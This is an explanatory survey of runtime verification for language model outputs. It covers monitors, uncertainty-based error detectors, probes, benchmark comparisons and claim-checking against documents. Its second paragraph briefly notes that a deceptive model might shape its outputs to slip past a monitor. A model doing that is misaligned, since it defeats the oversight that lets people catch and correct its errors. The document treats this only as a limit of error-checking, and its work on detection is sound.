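# Runtime verification of language model outputs: detecting inconsistent and erroneous answers in general and domain-specific use

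## What runtime verification means for a language model

Runtime verification checks one actual execution of a system against a stated property, during the run or just after it. Engineers developed it for ordinary software, where a small program, called the monitor, checks a larger one as it runs and reports when the larger one breaks a rule. Researchers now apply the method to language models, the systems that generate text for chatbots and AI agents. Here the monitor checks the model's output and flags an answer when it is false, breaks a rule or contradicts something else. The model being checked is called the target model.

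Runtime verification addresses mistakes, not deliberate deception by a model or misuse by people. A deceptive model might shape its outputs to get past the monitor, and a check for errors would let through instructions for a harmful act if they were accurate and free of contradictions.

### Traces, specifications and verdicts

The field took its name from a 2001 workshop, which became a yearly conference in 2010. *Introduction to Runtime Verification* (Bartocci, Falcone and colleagues, 2018) explains the field's vocabulary with a traffic light. An event is anything an observer can record about the light, such as green coming on. A trace is the sequence of events from a single run, such as "green, yellow, red, green". A property is the set of acceptable traces, and a specification is a written statement of that property. For example, one rule might be that yellow never comes on immediately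 after red, which the trace "green, red, yellow" would break.

Even a rule this simple can be ambiguous in English. Suppose the rule is "green is followed by red" and a pedestrian presses the button while the light is green. The trace becomes "green, button, red", which breaks the rule if "followed by" means "immediately followed by", even though the light worked correctly. Engineers therefore write specifications in formal languages, where each statement has one fixed meaning. They also choose carefully which events to record, because a monitor can check only what the trace contains.

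*A Brief Account of Runtime Verification* (Leucker and Schallhart, 2008) defines a monitor as a device that reads a finite trace and yields a verdict. A monitor can work online, while the system runs, or offline, on a recording. It only produces the verdict, so stopping or repairing the system requires additional mechanisms.

A runtime monitor needs a third verdict, inconclusive, besides satisfied and violated. Suppose the rule is that nothing bad may happen before a program runs its "init" function, which prepares it for work. The rule is permanently violated if something bad happens first, and permanently satisfied if init runs first. Until one of these happens, the verdict is inconclusive. Some rules can never reach one of the final verdicts. A monitor can establish that "nothing bad ever happens" has been violated, but not that it has been satisfied, because the next event might be the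 bad one. *Runtime Verification for LTL and TLTL*, by Bauer, Leucker and Schallhart, applies this three-valued scheme to monitoring rules about order in time. Under the scheme, a monitor must not give a final verdict while some continuation of the run could still overturn it, and must give one as soon as no continuation could.

The inconclusive verdict is still necessary when a language model's answer is complete, because the text may leave out a fact on which the rule depends. *RVLLM* (Zhang, Lee and colleagues, 2025) presents a framework for checking model outputs against expert-written rules, and the framework therefore lets each statement be true, false or unknown.

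### Between testing and proof

Testing and proof are two older ways of gaining confidence in software before anyone relies on it. Testing runs the system on a selection of inputs, so it can find errors but cannot prove that none remain (Leucker and Stolz, *Runtime Verification*). Proof covers every possible run. Its automatic form, model checking, searches all the runs of a mathematical model of the system for one that breaks a required property. The number of states to search is often enormous, and the result holds for the model, which may differ from the real program.

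Runtime verification is a smaller problem than model checking because a monitor checks whether one observed trace is acceptable, rather than whether all possible runs are. Leucker and Schallhart point out that this often takes far less computation and requires no model of the system's internals. However, a monitor gives no information about runs that have not happened, and it detects a violation only once it has occurred. Leucker and Schallhart also describe a monitor that stays in the finished product as "testing forever".

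Proof is currently a weak option for verifying language models. *SoK* (2026), a survey of formal methods for fact-checking, treats verification of a whole system as impractical when the system contains a large language model, and presents runtime verification as a complement to proof, not a replacement for it. Zhang and colleagues add that existing proof methods for neural networks mostly suit simpler networks that classify inputs. Those methods also target general properties, such as stability under small changes to the input, so they are of little use for checking whether an answer complies with a particular law.

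Testing before release is comparatively easy, and developers do a lot of it. It produces a benchmark score, which summarizes behavior on selected tasks. *Reliability is a user-specific property of large language models* (Zhao, 2026) sharply distinguishes this score from reliability, which is the probability that the model will provide the required service without failure in future use, under stated conditions. Reliability can therefore differ between two users of the same model. Leucker and Schallhart had already identified monitoring as better than testing when behavior depends heavily on an environment that no one can describe precisely. This applies to language models because nobody can list in advance what users will type.

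In *Toward Safe LLM Agents*, Dantas, Nowroozi and colleagues (2026) reviewed 38 studies on specifying and enforcing rules for agents, meaning language models that act through software tools. They judged runtime monitoring the most mature way to enforce such rules, but found that its guarantees cover only single steps or short stretches of a task. They gave most of their main findings the lowest grade of certainty because each rests on one or two studies in narrow domains.

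### What changes when the output is text

Unlike a traffic light controller, which produces clearly defined events, a language model produces prose, and it can word the same claim in many ways. Before a monitor can apply a rule, a system has to pick out the relevant claims and turn them into statements that are either true or false, or into logical formulas. This step is called formalization. Often another language model does it, and that model can misread the text. The trace can be a single answer, the steps of a piece of reasoning, or a whole conversation. Rules over such a trace can be written in temporal logic, a formal language for statements about order in time.

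The same question can also get different answers. Some of this variation is deliberate, because a model computes a probability for each possible next piece of text and then draws one at random. Developers can turn the randomness off by setting a parameter called temperature to zero, so that the model always picks the most likely piece. Yet Thinking Machines' *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* reports that commercial services still give varying answers at that setting. *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* traces such variation to rounding. Changing the number or version of the processors, or how many requests they handle at once, alters the arithmetic very slightly, and a tiny difference early in an answer can grow into a different line of reasoning. A monitor therefore needs to check every output, even when it has already approved an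 earlier answer to the same question.

The hardest change concerns the specification, because no one has an exact statement of what makes a summary faithful or a piece of advice sound. Zhang and colleagues observe that most runtime checks for language models work in open domains, where specifications are ambiguous and informal, and that some detectors test for stability instead of correctness, treating an answer as suspect if it changes when the question is repeated. Some domains do have exact rules. Singapore's rapid transit regulations, for example, forbid chewing gum on railway premises, and a monitor can check an answer about a passenger's conduct directly against that rule.

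### Erroneous and inconsistent outputs

An output is erroneous if it is false or breaks a rule that applies to it. For example, the answer "February 2024 had 28 days" is erroneous because 2024 was a leap year.

An inconsistent output contradicts another output of the same model, its own context or a stated rule. Zhang and colleagues give an example from GPT-4.1 nano, a small OpenAI model, which answered that 15.12 is greater than 15.2. If that were true, 151.2 would be greater than 152, because multiplying both numbers by ten preserves their order. But when the researchers' program gave the model this second comparison, it answered that 151.2 is not greater than 152. At least one of the answers is wrong, but the contradiction alone does not show which.

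Consistent answers can still be wrong. A model might say every time that February 2024 had 28 days and that March 1 came the day after February 28. Detecting this mistake requires checking the answers against a calendar or the leap-year rule, because comparing them with one another would show no conflict.

Even the strongest models answer inconsistently. Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026), in *Humanity's First Exam*, tested 18 models on 544 prompts that people find easy, grouped into families of four close variants. One prompt asks how many coffee mugs in the foreground of a picture have no steam; another asks for the color of the third letter of each word in a neon sign. The five best models got 96% to 98% right on a single try and 100% when allowed several. But when a model had to answer every variant in a family correctly on every run, these five averaged 85.8%, ranging from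 80.5% to 92.4%. Since these models could solve every family at least some of the time, their failures look more like lapses than a lack of ability.

These figures overstate how often a strong model gets easy questions wrong in general. The Google researchers built each family from a seed prompt, and they kept a seed only if some model on a test panel had failed it at least once. Visual perception also accounts for 73% of the wrong answers, so someone who works only with text would see fewer errors. Still, small error rates add up over many answers. If each answer is right with probability 0.97 and errors are independent, the probability that every answer is right is about 0.89 for four answers (0.97⁴) and about 0.54 for twenty.

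Rewording a question has a similar effect on text alone. *Revealing what benchmark scores hide* (2026) compares ordinary accuracy with the share of questions that a model gets right in every wording. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, the median over 21 models was 93.8% for accuracy and 77.8% for the stricter measure. On MMLU, a set of multiple-choice questions from many subjects, the medians were 70.6% and 46.1%. On TruthfulQA, whose questions play on common misconceptions, the median model got no wording right for 23.4% of the questions. Its wrong answers may have differed between wordings, but a check that looks only for disagreement would miss any that stayed the same.

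Finding contradictions automatically takes two ideas from logic, entailment and satisfiability. One statement entails another if the second must be true whenever the first is. For example, "the parcel weighs 12 kilograms" entails "the parcel weighs more than 10 kilograms". (Researchers who work on text often use the word more loosely, for whatever a reader would normally infer.) An SMT (satisfiability modulo theories) solver is a program that decides whether logical formulas, including ones with numbers, are satisfiable, meaning that they can all be true together. It can also test entailment, because A entails B exactly when A and the denial of B cannot both be true. Suppose a carrier charges extra for every parcel above 10 kilograms, a customer's parcel weighs 12, and a model tells the customer there is no extra charge. Given these three statements as formulas, the solver reports that they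 cannot all be true.

### Measuring a monitor

A monitor's detection rate is the share of bad outputs on which it raises an alarm, and its false alarm rate is the share of good outputs on which it does so. A wrong approval is a bad output that the monitor certifies as correct. A monitor that can return an inconclusive verdict can miss an error without approving it, because that verdict neither raises an alarm nor certifies the output.

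*Maximizing LLM Utility While Managing LLM Fallibility* (2026) cites a study in which GPT-4, a model from 2023, judged 100 plans for Blocksworld, a puzzle about rearranging stacks of blocks.

| | Alarm | Approval |
|---|---|---|
| 45 invalid plans | 7 | 38 |
| 55 valid plans | 1 | 54 |

The detection rate is 7 out of 45, or about 16%, and the false alarm rate is 1 out of 55, or about 2%. The judge wrongly approved the other 38 invalid plans. Reporting only the overall accuracy, 61 correct verdicts out of 100, would hide that 7 of the judge's 8 alarms were correct but its approvals were unreliable, with 38 of 92 wrong. These last two proportions also depend on how common errors are among the outputs.

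Many detectors return a score instead of a verdict, and whoever runs them chooses the threshold at which a score triggers an alarm. A lower threshold catches more errors but causes more false alarms. Researchers often compare such detectors by AUROC, which requires no threshold. AUROC is the probability that a detector scores a random bad output as more suspect than a random good one. If two bad outputs score 0.9 and 0.4, and two good ones score 0.6 and 0.1, the bad output scores higher in three of the four possible bad-good pairs, so the AUROC is 0.75. Guessing gives 0.5, and scoring every bad output above every good one gives 1. A high AUROC does not show how many false alarms a detector produces at the threshold in use.

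Papers in this literature use "positive" in opposite senses. Zhang and colleagues count a violation as positive, so a "true positive" is a detected error and a "false positive" is a false alarm. Bartocci and colleagues apply "positive" to desired behavior. Where a paper treats approval of an answer as the positive result, a "false positive" is a wrong approval, usually the more serious mistake, so a low "false positive rate" does not mean a low false alarm rate.

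## Detecting errors from a model's own uncertainty

Language models tend to make more errors on questions where they assign similar probabilities to several different answers. A monitor can therefore look for errors using only the target model's own uncertainty, without documents or rules written for a particular domain. It can examine the probabilities behind an answer, ask the question again and compare the answers, reword the question, or inspect the model's internal activations. Papers on these general-purpose detectors usually call the errors hallucinations, a loose term for fluent statements that are false or unsupported.

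The choice of method depends on how much access someone has to the model. Anyone who can query a model can collect its text, and some services also return probabilities. Only someone who holds the model's weights, the learned numbers that define it, can inspect its internal computations.

### Token probabilities

A model writes in tokens, which are words or parts of words. The simplest detector records the probability that the model gave to each token in its answer. Suppose an answer consists of three tokens with probabilities 0.9, 0.8 and 0.3. The probability of the whole answer is their product, 0.216, but such products shrink as answers get longer. Many detectors therefore use perplexity, which corrects for the number of tokens n:

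perplexity = exp(−(1/n) Σ log pᵢ)

Here the result is about 1.67, and a higher value makes an answer more suspect. Another detector uses only the lowest probability, 0.3 in this case, because a single wrong name or number can make an answer false.

These scores take almost no extra computation, since the model computes the probabilities anyway, and they can match methods that need much more. *Capability Self-Assessment in Large Language Models* (Yang, Shirkavand and colleagues, 2026) compared ways of predicting whether Qwen3-4B, a small open model, could solve a mathematics problem in at least one of five attempts. The lowest token probability in one answer achieved a macro F1 of 0.76, on a scale from 0 to 1 that gives equal weight to solvable and unsolvable problems. Self-consistency scored 0.78 and semantic entropy 0.75, but both methods compare five answers.

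However, token probabilities also reflect wording. A model might give the same date every time but divide its probability among "in 1869", "it opened in 1869" and "the year was 1869", so each version looks uncertain even though they all mean the same thing.

A monitor can also prompt the target model to assess its own answer. In self-evaluation, or P(True), the monitor gives the model its answer, prompts it to judge whether the answer is true, and uses the probability of the reply "True" as a confidence score. A cruder version prompts the model to state its confidence in words or numbers, and needs only the model's text output.

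### Comparing several answers

SelfCheckGPT, which Manakul, Liusie and Gales published in 2023, also works from text alone. It asks the model the same question several times, with random sampling left on, and compares each sentence of the main answer with each of the other answers. One version uses an entailment classifier, a small model that estimates whether one text entails another, contradicts it or does neither. A sentence gets a high score when the other answers contradict it. For example, a sentence in a biography that gives a physicist's birthplace as Leeds is suspect if the other answers name different towns.

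Comparing long answers sentence by sentence takes a lot of computation. *CheckEmbed* (Besta, Paleari and colleagues, 2024) compares whole answers instead. It uses an embedding model to turn each answer into a vector, a long list of numbers. Texts with similar meanings get vectors that point in similar directions. The program computes the cosine of the angle between every pair of vectors, which is 1 when they point the same way, and combines the results into one score. Low similarity suggests an error. For ten answers of twenty sentences each, the entailment version of SelfCheckGPT runs its classifier about 200 times, while CheckEmbed computes ten embeddings and 45 cosines, which take little computation.

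Besta and colleagues tested both methods on 238 machine-written biographies whose sentences people had labeled for accuracy. The correlation with the human labels was 0.74 for SelfCheckGPT's entailment version and between 0.67 and 0.74 for CheckEmbed, depending on the embedding model. CheckEmbed's advantage is therefore mainly speed, and the most accurate embedding models lose some of that advantage because they have about 7 billion parameters each. A single score for the whole answer also doesn't identify which sentence is wrong.

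Both methods only measure disagreement. Replacing the answer with the one that most samples give is a separate step, a repair.

### Semantic entropy

Semantic entropy measures how widely the sampled answers spread over different meanings. Kuhn, Gal and Farquhar introduced it in 2023, and Farquhar and colleagues followed with a study in *Nature* in 2024. A program samples several answers and groups them by meaning with an entailment classifier. Two answers belong in the same group if each entails the other, as "it opened in 1869" and "the opening year was 1869" do. "It opened in November 1869" entails "it opened in 1869", but not the other way round, so an extra detail can put two compatible answers in different groups. The program then computes the entropy over the groups:

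H = −Σ p log p

Here p is the share of answers in each group, although some versions weight the answers by their probability. The unit is the nat when the logarithms are natural.

Suppose a model is asked ten times when the Suez Canal opened, and it answers 1869 seven times, 1859 twice and 1896 once. The entropy H is the sum of −p ln p over the three answers, which is 0.25 + 0.32 + 0.23, or about 0.80 nats. Ten answers with ten different meanings would give the maximum, ln 10, or about 2.30 nats. The canal opened in 1869, but if all ten answers were 1859, the entropy would be 0, the same as for ten correct answers.

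The score applies to the question as a whole, so in the first case it is 0.80 whether the user received the correct answer, 1869, or the stray 1896. It is also coarse when there are few samples. Five answers allow only seven combinations of group sizes, from all five in one group to each in its own, so a detector that counts answers can return only seven different values.

### Rewording the question

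Another test changes the input slightly and measures how far the output shifts. RoMA (Robustness Measurement and Assessment) began as a method for image classifiers, and Levy, Ashrov and Katz (2025) adapted it to text in *Towards Robust LLMs*. Their version applies to models that choose between fixed labels, such as positive and negative sentiment.

The program produces up to 1,000 variants of a sentence by replacing randomly chosen words with words of similar meaning. It uses word embeddings to find replacements whose similarity to the original word exceeds 0.65. The classifier labels every variant, and the program records the classifier's confidence in the second most likely label. With two labels, the output flips when that confidence passes 0.5. If the recorded values are normally distributed, or can be transformed to be, their mean and standard deviation give the probability of a flip.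 For example, with a mean of 0.2 and a standard deviation of 0.1, the 0.5 threshold lies three standard deviations above the mean, so the probability of a flip is about 0.1%.

Levy and colleagues first checked RoMA's estimates on six very small networks for which another program could calculate the exact answer. The estimates were within one percentage point of it. They then tested two versions of a sentiment classifier with 110 million parameters on 1,821 sentences, and about 97% of the sentence variants kept the correct label. The run took less than 36 minutes, or about a second per sentence. A second test, which replaced single characters to imitate typing errors, took more than ten hours.

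In the published version of *Statistical Runtime Verification for LLMs via Robustness Estimation*, Levy, Ashrov and Katz (2026) assess RoMA as an online monitor and call the results promising. Their experiments differ considerably from that use. A chatbot's free text has no second most likely label, and calling a large model 1,000 times to check one answer would be very expensive. Word embeddings also tend to place opposites such as "good" and "bad" close together, so the correct label may differ for some variants.

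*BEACON* (Bera, Ali and colleagues, 2026) uses a simpler form of the test that works on free text. It rewords the question once and compares the embeddings of the answers to the two versions. This comparison is one of many signals in the detector and accounted for only 2.6% of the detector's predictive power.

### Probes

A probe is a small classifier that takes a model's internal activations as input. These activations are vectors of up to several thousand numbers, which each layer of the model produces for every token. To build a probe, researchers collect answers from the target model, label them right or wrong, save the activations behind each one, and train the classifier to predict the label. The trained probe needs only the activations from the answer already given, so it requires no extra generations. An early example is SAPLMA, which Azaria and Mitchell published in 2023.

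Yao, Feng and Xia (2026), in *When Answers Stray from Questions*, try to separate the signs of an error from the subject of the question. They take the activation vectors at the last token of the question, h_Q, and at the last token of the answer, h_A. From the answer's vector they subtract the part that points in the same direction as the question's:

v = h_A − (h_A · h_Q / ‖h_Q‖²) h_Q

In two dimensions, if h_A is (3, 4) and h_Q is (1, 0), the remainder v is (0, 4). The program computes v at every layer, then keeps the layers and individual numbers that best separate right answers from wrong ones in the training data. A small neural network makes the final prediction from these numbers and selected numbers from the question's vector.

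Yao and colleagues tested this probe on four open models of 2 to 30 billion parameters and four sets of questions. Its AUROC ranged from 0.78 to 0.92, compared with 0.74 to 0.87 for SAPLMA and 0.66 to 0.81 for a ten-sample method related to semantic entropy. The new probe added less than 2% to the computation needed to generate the answer. These scores are for questions like those in the training data, and all the probes scored lower on an unfamiliar subject.

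### How well the detectors perform

Scores from different papers are hard to compare because each team chooses its own models, questions and settings. In *OpenHalDet*, Li, Fang and colleagues (2026) therefore ran 16 detectors on the same answers. They used 17 datasets and four open models with 3 to 14 billion parameters, two from the Llama family and two from Qwen3. Detectors that compare answers had five samples per question. GPT-4o mini, an OpenAI model, labeled the answers by comparing them with reference answers. The table gives the range of AUROC across the four models.

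| Detector | What it uses | Question answering | Mathematics | Summaries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stated confidence | Text | 0.62–0.68 | 0.54–0.66 | 0.51–0.56 |
| SelfCheckGPT (entailment) | Text of several samples | 0.63–0.74 | 0.61–0.81 | 0.59–0.70 |
| Perplexity | Token probabilities | 0.67–0.76 | 0.63–0.78 | 0.54–0.64 |
| Self-evaluation | Token probabilities | 0.68–0.77 | 0.76–0.82 | 0.59–0.64 |
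| Semantic entropy | Several samples and their probabilities | 0.59–0.66 | 0.51–0.62 | 0.52–0.56 |
| SAPLMA probe | Activations and labeled answers | 0.74–0.81 | 0.75–0.83 | 0.57–0.67 |

On question answering, semantic entropy did worse than plain perplexity for every model, despite needing several times as much computation. The probe did best on average, but Li and colleagues trained it on labeled answers from each dataset, which gave it an advantage over the other five detectors in the table, which had no training. No detector was reliable on summaries. Perplexity may not do as well in other settings either, since it scored only 0.52 to 0.62 for three of the four models that Yao and colleagues tested.

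The benchmark's lowest scores may also overstate how well those detectors work. More than a dozen are between 0.50 and 0.51, and none is below 0.50. Detectors with no real signal would normally score on both sides of 0.50, so the researchers may have reversed the scores that fell below it.

*HalluScan* (Cherif, 2026), a smaller benchmark of 600 answers from four models of 1.5 to 3 billion parameters, discloses such reversals. Its sampling methods use five samples per question. Self-evaluation scored 0.688, and self-consistency, which measures agreement between samples, scored 0.638. Semantic entropy scored 0.473, slightly worse than guessing, and 0.527 after Cherif reversed its direction. Cherif attributes the original score to these small models repeating common misconceptions consistently, while their correct answers varied more.

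The ranking of the top two is uncertain because the difference between them is not statistically significant, and self-consistency comes first if each combination of model and dataset counts equally. The paper also describes self-evaluation in one place as the model rating its own claims and in another as a comparison of sampled answers, so it is unclear exactly what the 0.688 measures.

Bera and colleagues argue that no single signal is enough. Their detector calls the target model 28 to 30 times per question and computes 31 features, including semantic entropy, the similarity of the answers' embeddings, token probabilities, and agreement between a direct answer and one with written reasoning. A classifier made of many small decision trees combines these features. On 7,617 questions from seven datasets, answered by Mistral-7B, semantic entropy alone scored 0.595. The combined detector's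 best run scored 0.825, and its main version averaged 0.812 over five runs.

This gap overstates the benefit of combining signals, because Bera and colleagues trained the combination on labeled answers but used semantic entropy as a raw score. Another raw entropy feature had an AUROC of 0.281. A value that far below 0.5 means the feature usually ranks answers in the wrong order, so reversing it would give about 0.72, much closer to the combination's score.

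Pooling the datasets may also have raised the score. The share of wrong answers ranged from 27% to 85% between datasets, so a classifier can score higher by recognizing which dataset a question comes from. When the researchers trained and tested on one dataset at a time, the combination scored between 0.54 and 0.75, although the smaller training sets may explain part of the drop. It did about as well as guessing on yes-or-no questions and on questions with no answer, which Mistral-7B answered anyway without showing uncertainty. The labels are also imprecise, because an answer counted as correct if its embedding was close enough to that of a reference answer, and this test can miss a small factual error.

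### Cost and access

Sampling multiplies the cost of each checked answer. With five extra samples, the target model generates about six times as much text. The samples can run in parallel, so the user's waiting time need not grow as much as the cost. Some of the cost is also avoidable. A version of Bera and colleagues' detector with five calls and four features scored 0.780, against 0.789 for the full version in the same comparison.

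Probes take far less compute to run but are harder to set up. They require the model's weights and a collection of labeled answers, and each new model requires a new probe because its activations differ. If a commercial model's weights are secret, only the developer can build a probe for it. Outside users can use only sampling, stated confidence and whatever probabilities the service returns.

### Errors that repeat

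Sampling cannot reveal an error that the model makes every time. *Too Consistent to Detect* (Tan, Sun and colleagues, 2025) studied such errors using general-knowledge and science questions. It called an error self-consistent if 15 random samples all had the same meaning as the model's most likely answer, and tested each detector separately on these errors and on errors that varied across samples.

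Semantic entropy scored 0.82–0.92 on the varying errors and 0.36–0.54 on the repeated ones. The low scores on repeated errors follow almost by definition, because semantic entropy measures differences in meaning between answers, and identical answers have none. But detectors that do not compare samples also did worse on repeated errors. Scores for token probabilities fell from 0.65–0.86 to 0.46–0.63, and scores for probes fell from 0.86–0.96 to 0.75–0.86. Repeated errors therefore look more like correct answers than varying errors do, even in the model's internal activations.

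Tan and colleagues also compared Qwen2.5 models of 3 to 72 billion parameters and Llama models of 1 to 70 billion. Larger models made far fewer errors that varied between samples, but about as many repeated errors or slightly more, so repeated errors made up a larger share of the total. If this trend continues in stronger models, comparing samples will catch a smaller share of their errors.

Different models seldom repeat the same errors. Llama-3.1-70B consistently made the same error on only 9.6% of the questions on which Qwen2.5-14B made a repeated error. The researchers therefore gave the answer to a second model and trained another probe on that model's activations. In one test on repeated errors, adding the second probe raised the AUROC from 0.825 to 0.879.

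### Fabrications that follow an earlier one

In long answers, one error can also lead to others, because the model continues from what it has already written. A model that invents a book, for instance, may then describe its plot. Chakrabarti (2026) argues in *Reliability Scales Inversely* that the model's own uncertainty is a poor guide to these later errors.

The argument compares the target model with a stronger reference model. For each possible next token x, let p_M(x) be the probability that the target model assigns and p_O(x) the probability that the reference model assigns. Their disagreement is

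δ(x) = log p_M(x) − log p_O(x)

The average of δ², taken over the tokens that the target model might produce, splits exactly into two parts:

E[δ²] = (E[δ])² + Var[δ]

The first part is the squared bias. The bias, E[δ], measures how far the two models disagree on average, and it equals the cross-entropy between them minus the target model's entropy. The second part, which Chakrabarti calls risk, measures how much the disagreement varies from token to token. The target model's uncertainty, measured by its entropy, appears as a separate term only in the first part.

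Suppose the target model gives "1869" a probability of 0.9 and "1859" a probability of 0.1. Its entropy is 0.33 nats. If the reference model assigns the same probabilities, bias and risk are both 0. If the reference model assigns 0.99 and 0.01, the squared bias is 0.02 and the risk is 0.52. The target model's entropy is the same in both cases, so it cannot distinguish them.

The algebra alone does not prove that detectors miss the risk, because the bias also depends on the reference model, and entropy and risk could still rise and fall together in practice. Chakrabarti measured this in Qwen3 models of 0.6 to 8 billion parameters, using a version of Claude with web search to label each claim as supported or unsupported. Entropy and risk rose together at the first unsupported claim, but entropy lost half of its increase within one token, while risk took three to five tokens to do so.

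Errors also came in runs. In answers with both supported and unsupported claims, the 8-billion-parameter model's next claim was unsupported 50% of the time after an unsupported claim and 29% after a supported one. For the smallest model, the figures were 80% and 74%. Chakrabarti then used the reference model to reduce the risk during generation while holding the bias fixed. Across six models from three families, this cut the rate of unsupported claims in the rest of the answer by 35% to 74%. This suggests that risk helps cause the later errors, but the reductions are for each model's best setting, which Chakrabarti chose after seeing the results.

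To test semantic entropy, Chakrabarti drew 25 fresh answers to each prompt. For each unsupported claim, an entailment classifier sorted these answers into those that entailed the claim, those that contradicted it and those that did neither. The score was the entropy over these three groups. Unsupported claims that directly followed another one scored 28% to 34% lower than the first in a run. In the 8-billion-parameter model, the first claims averaged 0.255 nats and the later ones 0.167. Overall, there were nearly four times as many later claims as first ones, though this ratio fell from about six in the smallest model to just over two in the largest.

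These scores are averages over false claims only, so they do not give a detection rate. If true claims late in an answer also score lower, the detector might still separate true from false equally well. The test's design may also explain the drop. A fresh answer is unlikely to mention a detail that depends on something the model made up earlier. If none of the 25 fresh answers mentions it, they all fall into the "neither" group and the entropy is 0, however uncertain the model was. A detector that counts missing support as a sign of error might still flag the claim.

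The small size of the models tested also limits the conclusion. The semantic entropy test used models of up to 8 billion parameters, far smaller than today's strongest systems, and Chakrabarti ran every model without the written reasoning that such systems often produce before answering. A separate analysis of how errors build up within an answer included models of up to 32 billion parameters. In one set of prompts, the largest model's rate of unsupported claims rose from about 11% at the start of an answer to roughly 28% at the end, while the smallest model's rose from 63% to about 72%. The largest model's rate grew faster in relative terms but remained lower throughout.

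## Checking claims against documents and with model judges

A monitor needs information from outside the model to catch errors that the model repeats every time. It can compare the answer with documents or have a second language model assess it. Both methods are still general-purpose.

Many systems already give the target model documents to work from. In retrieval-augmented generation, a program searches a collection for relevant passages, and the model answers from them. The model can still make errors. *GauntletScore* (Hobbs and Hinson, 2026) cites an October 2026 ranking by the company Vectara of how often models hallucinate when summarizing a supplied document. The rate ranged from 6.5% to 19.2% for the latest models from Google, xAI, Anthropic and OpenAI.

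### From an answer to a verdict

Suppose someone asks about the Suez Canal and a model answers, "It opened in 1869, and Egypt nationalized it in 1965." The opening date is right, but Egypt nationalized the canal in 1956. A typical monitor checks the answer in five steps, and each step can introduce an error.

| Step | Correct result | Possible error |
|---|---|---|
| Split the answer into claims | "It opened in 1869" and "Egypt nationalized it in 1965" | The program drops "in 1965", which makes the false claim true |
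| Make each claim stand alone | "The Suez Canal opened in 1869" and "Egypt nationalized the Suez Canal in 1965" | "It" stays in the nationalization claim, which could now be about Egypt's banks |
| Retrieve passages | One passage on the opening and one on the nationalization | The search returns shipping figures for the canal in 1965 |
| Compare claims with passages | The passages support the opening date and contradict the nationalization date | The checker matches "nationalized" and "Suez Canal" but misses the wrong year |
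| Combine the verdicts | The answer fails because one claim fails | The program averages the verdicts and passes the answer as half right |

A language model usually splits the answer into claims, and manual checks suggest that it rarely distorts the meaning. In *Fine-Grained Uncertainty Quantification for Long-Form Language Model Outputs* (2026), two researchers examined 410 claims from 15 answers. One claim misstated the answer, and 13 others did not make sense on their own. *VetScore* (2026), which checks answers to veterinary questions, reports splitting problems in 11 of 120 text segments, including five where the meaning shifted slightly. Correcting the faulty splits barely changed the final scores.

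A bad split can still make the final verdict wrong even if every later check is right, as *Reasoning-CV* (2025) points out. Sentences that depend on a connecting word are most at risk of a bad split. For example, splitting the false statement "the canal closed in 1967 because of an earthquake" into "the canal closed in 1967" and "there was an earthquake in 1967" removes the false claim about the cause, which was actually a war. The survey *SoK* found no accepted criterion for when a split preserves the truth of the original. Examples and hypothetical cases should be left out of the process. *DecMetrics* (2025) notes that treating them as factual claims can penalize an answer unfairly.

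*The Alignment Bottleneck in Decomposition-Based Claim Verification* (2026) reports that studies disagree on whether splitting claims into parts improves the final verdict. Results are also mixed for Hobbs and Hinson's checker, which their company sells. It checks a claim part by part and combines the verdicts of several models. On summaries of long news articles, many of which had a single wrong detail among correct ones, it caught 33 of 57 unsupported claims, while one of its component models, reading each summary as a whole, caught 21. But on claims from Wikipedia, the checker approved only 71% of the supported ones, compared with 88% for the component model. It sometimes rejected a fair paraphrase or failed to confirm a claim because a trivial detail was missing.

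Checking a claim against documents depends on retrieving the right ones. Programs often search by similarity of meaning or wording, and *Fact in Fragments* (2025) warns that this can return passages that resemble the claim but do not bear on it. A search can also miss the one document that refutes a claim. No program can show that it has searched the whole web, so *SoK* proposes guaranteeing only that the search considered every qualifying document in a named collection up to a stated date.

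In the comparison step, a passage can support a claim, contradict it or contain nothing about it. *SoK* criticizes systems that treat missing evidence as evidence of falsity, but many benchmarks merge contradiction and missing evidence into one label, "not supported". This makes sense for a summary, which should contain only what the document supports, but less sense for a general question, where a failed search should give an inconclusive verdict.

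For the last step, *Distill and Align Decomposition for Enhanced Claim Verification* (2026) passes a statement only if all its parts pass. Under this rule, a false alarm becomes more likely as the number of parts grows. If a checker wrongly rejects 10% of supported parts, and these mistakes are independent, it will wrongly reject 41% of statements that have five parts, all supported (1 − 0.9⁵).

### Support is not truth

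A checker that compares an answer with a supplied document tests whether the document supports the answer, not whether the answer is true. *Jev-as-a-Judge for RAG Claim Verification* (Do Rosario and Atef, 2026) states the usual convention that a true claim counts as unsupported if it does not follow from the document. Likewise, a false claim counts as supported if it does follow. For example, if the document wrongly gives 1859, the year construction began, as the year the Suez Canal opened, the checker should approve the answer "1859" and reject the correct answer, "1869".

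Language models do not reliably distinguish whether a document supports a claim from whether the claim is true. In *Judging Against the Reference* (2026), researchers replaced the reference answer that models were given to grade against. The models tended to rely on their own stored knowledge instead of the replacement. When the replacement agreed with that knowledge, they graded almost as accurately as with the original reference. Relying on stored knowledge would help if the document were wrong, but it would cause errors if the document were right and the model's knowledge were out of date.

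### Small trained checkers

An entailment classifier can compare the claim with the passage directly. In 2024, researchers adapted this idea to language model output. Amazon's RefChecker split answers into triplets of subject, relation and object, such as (Egypt, nationalized, Suez Canal), and labeled each one as entailed, contradicted or neither. MiniCheck, by Tang, Laban and Durrett, was a small model trained on artificial examples of supported and unsupported claims. It matched GPT-4 at a fraction of the cost, which matters because a monitor has to call its checker many times for each answer. LLM-AggreFact's *A Leaderboard for Grounded Factuality* estimated at the time that checking a response with GPT-4 could easily cost ten times as much as producing it.

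LLM-AggreFact is also the main benchmark for this task. It combines 11 datasets of documents and claims, with human labels for whether the document supports the claim. The score is balanced accuracy, which gives equal weight to supported and unsupported claims:

balanced accuracy = (detection rate + 1 − false alarm rate) / 2

Guessing gives 50%. The benchmark computes this score for each dataset and averages the results. A later MiniCheck model with 7 billion parameters led the ranking in 2024, and *HalluGuard* (2025) lists its average as 77.4%. By mid-November 2026, two years later, the best published score was only about two points higher, at 79.5%, and Hobbs and Hinson's checker matched it.

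Faulty labels may hide some of the progress. Seo, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying the Verifiers*, examined 1,749 examples from 14 datasets, including all 11 in LLM-AggreFact. They judged 117 labels wrong and 159 examples ambiguous, about 16% of the total. After they corrected the labels and removed the ambiguous cases, the 7-billion-parameter MiniCheck fell from second to fifth place among nine models. Every model's score rose, but partly because the researchers inspected only cases where at least one of four language models disagreed with the human label. The cases they removed were therefore ones where models tend to be marked wrong.

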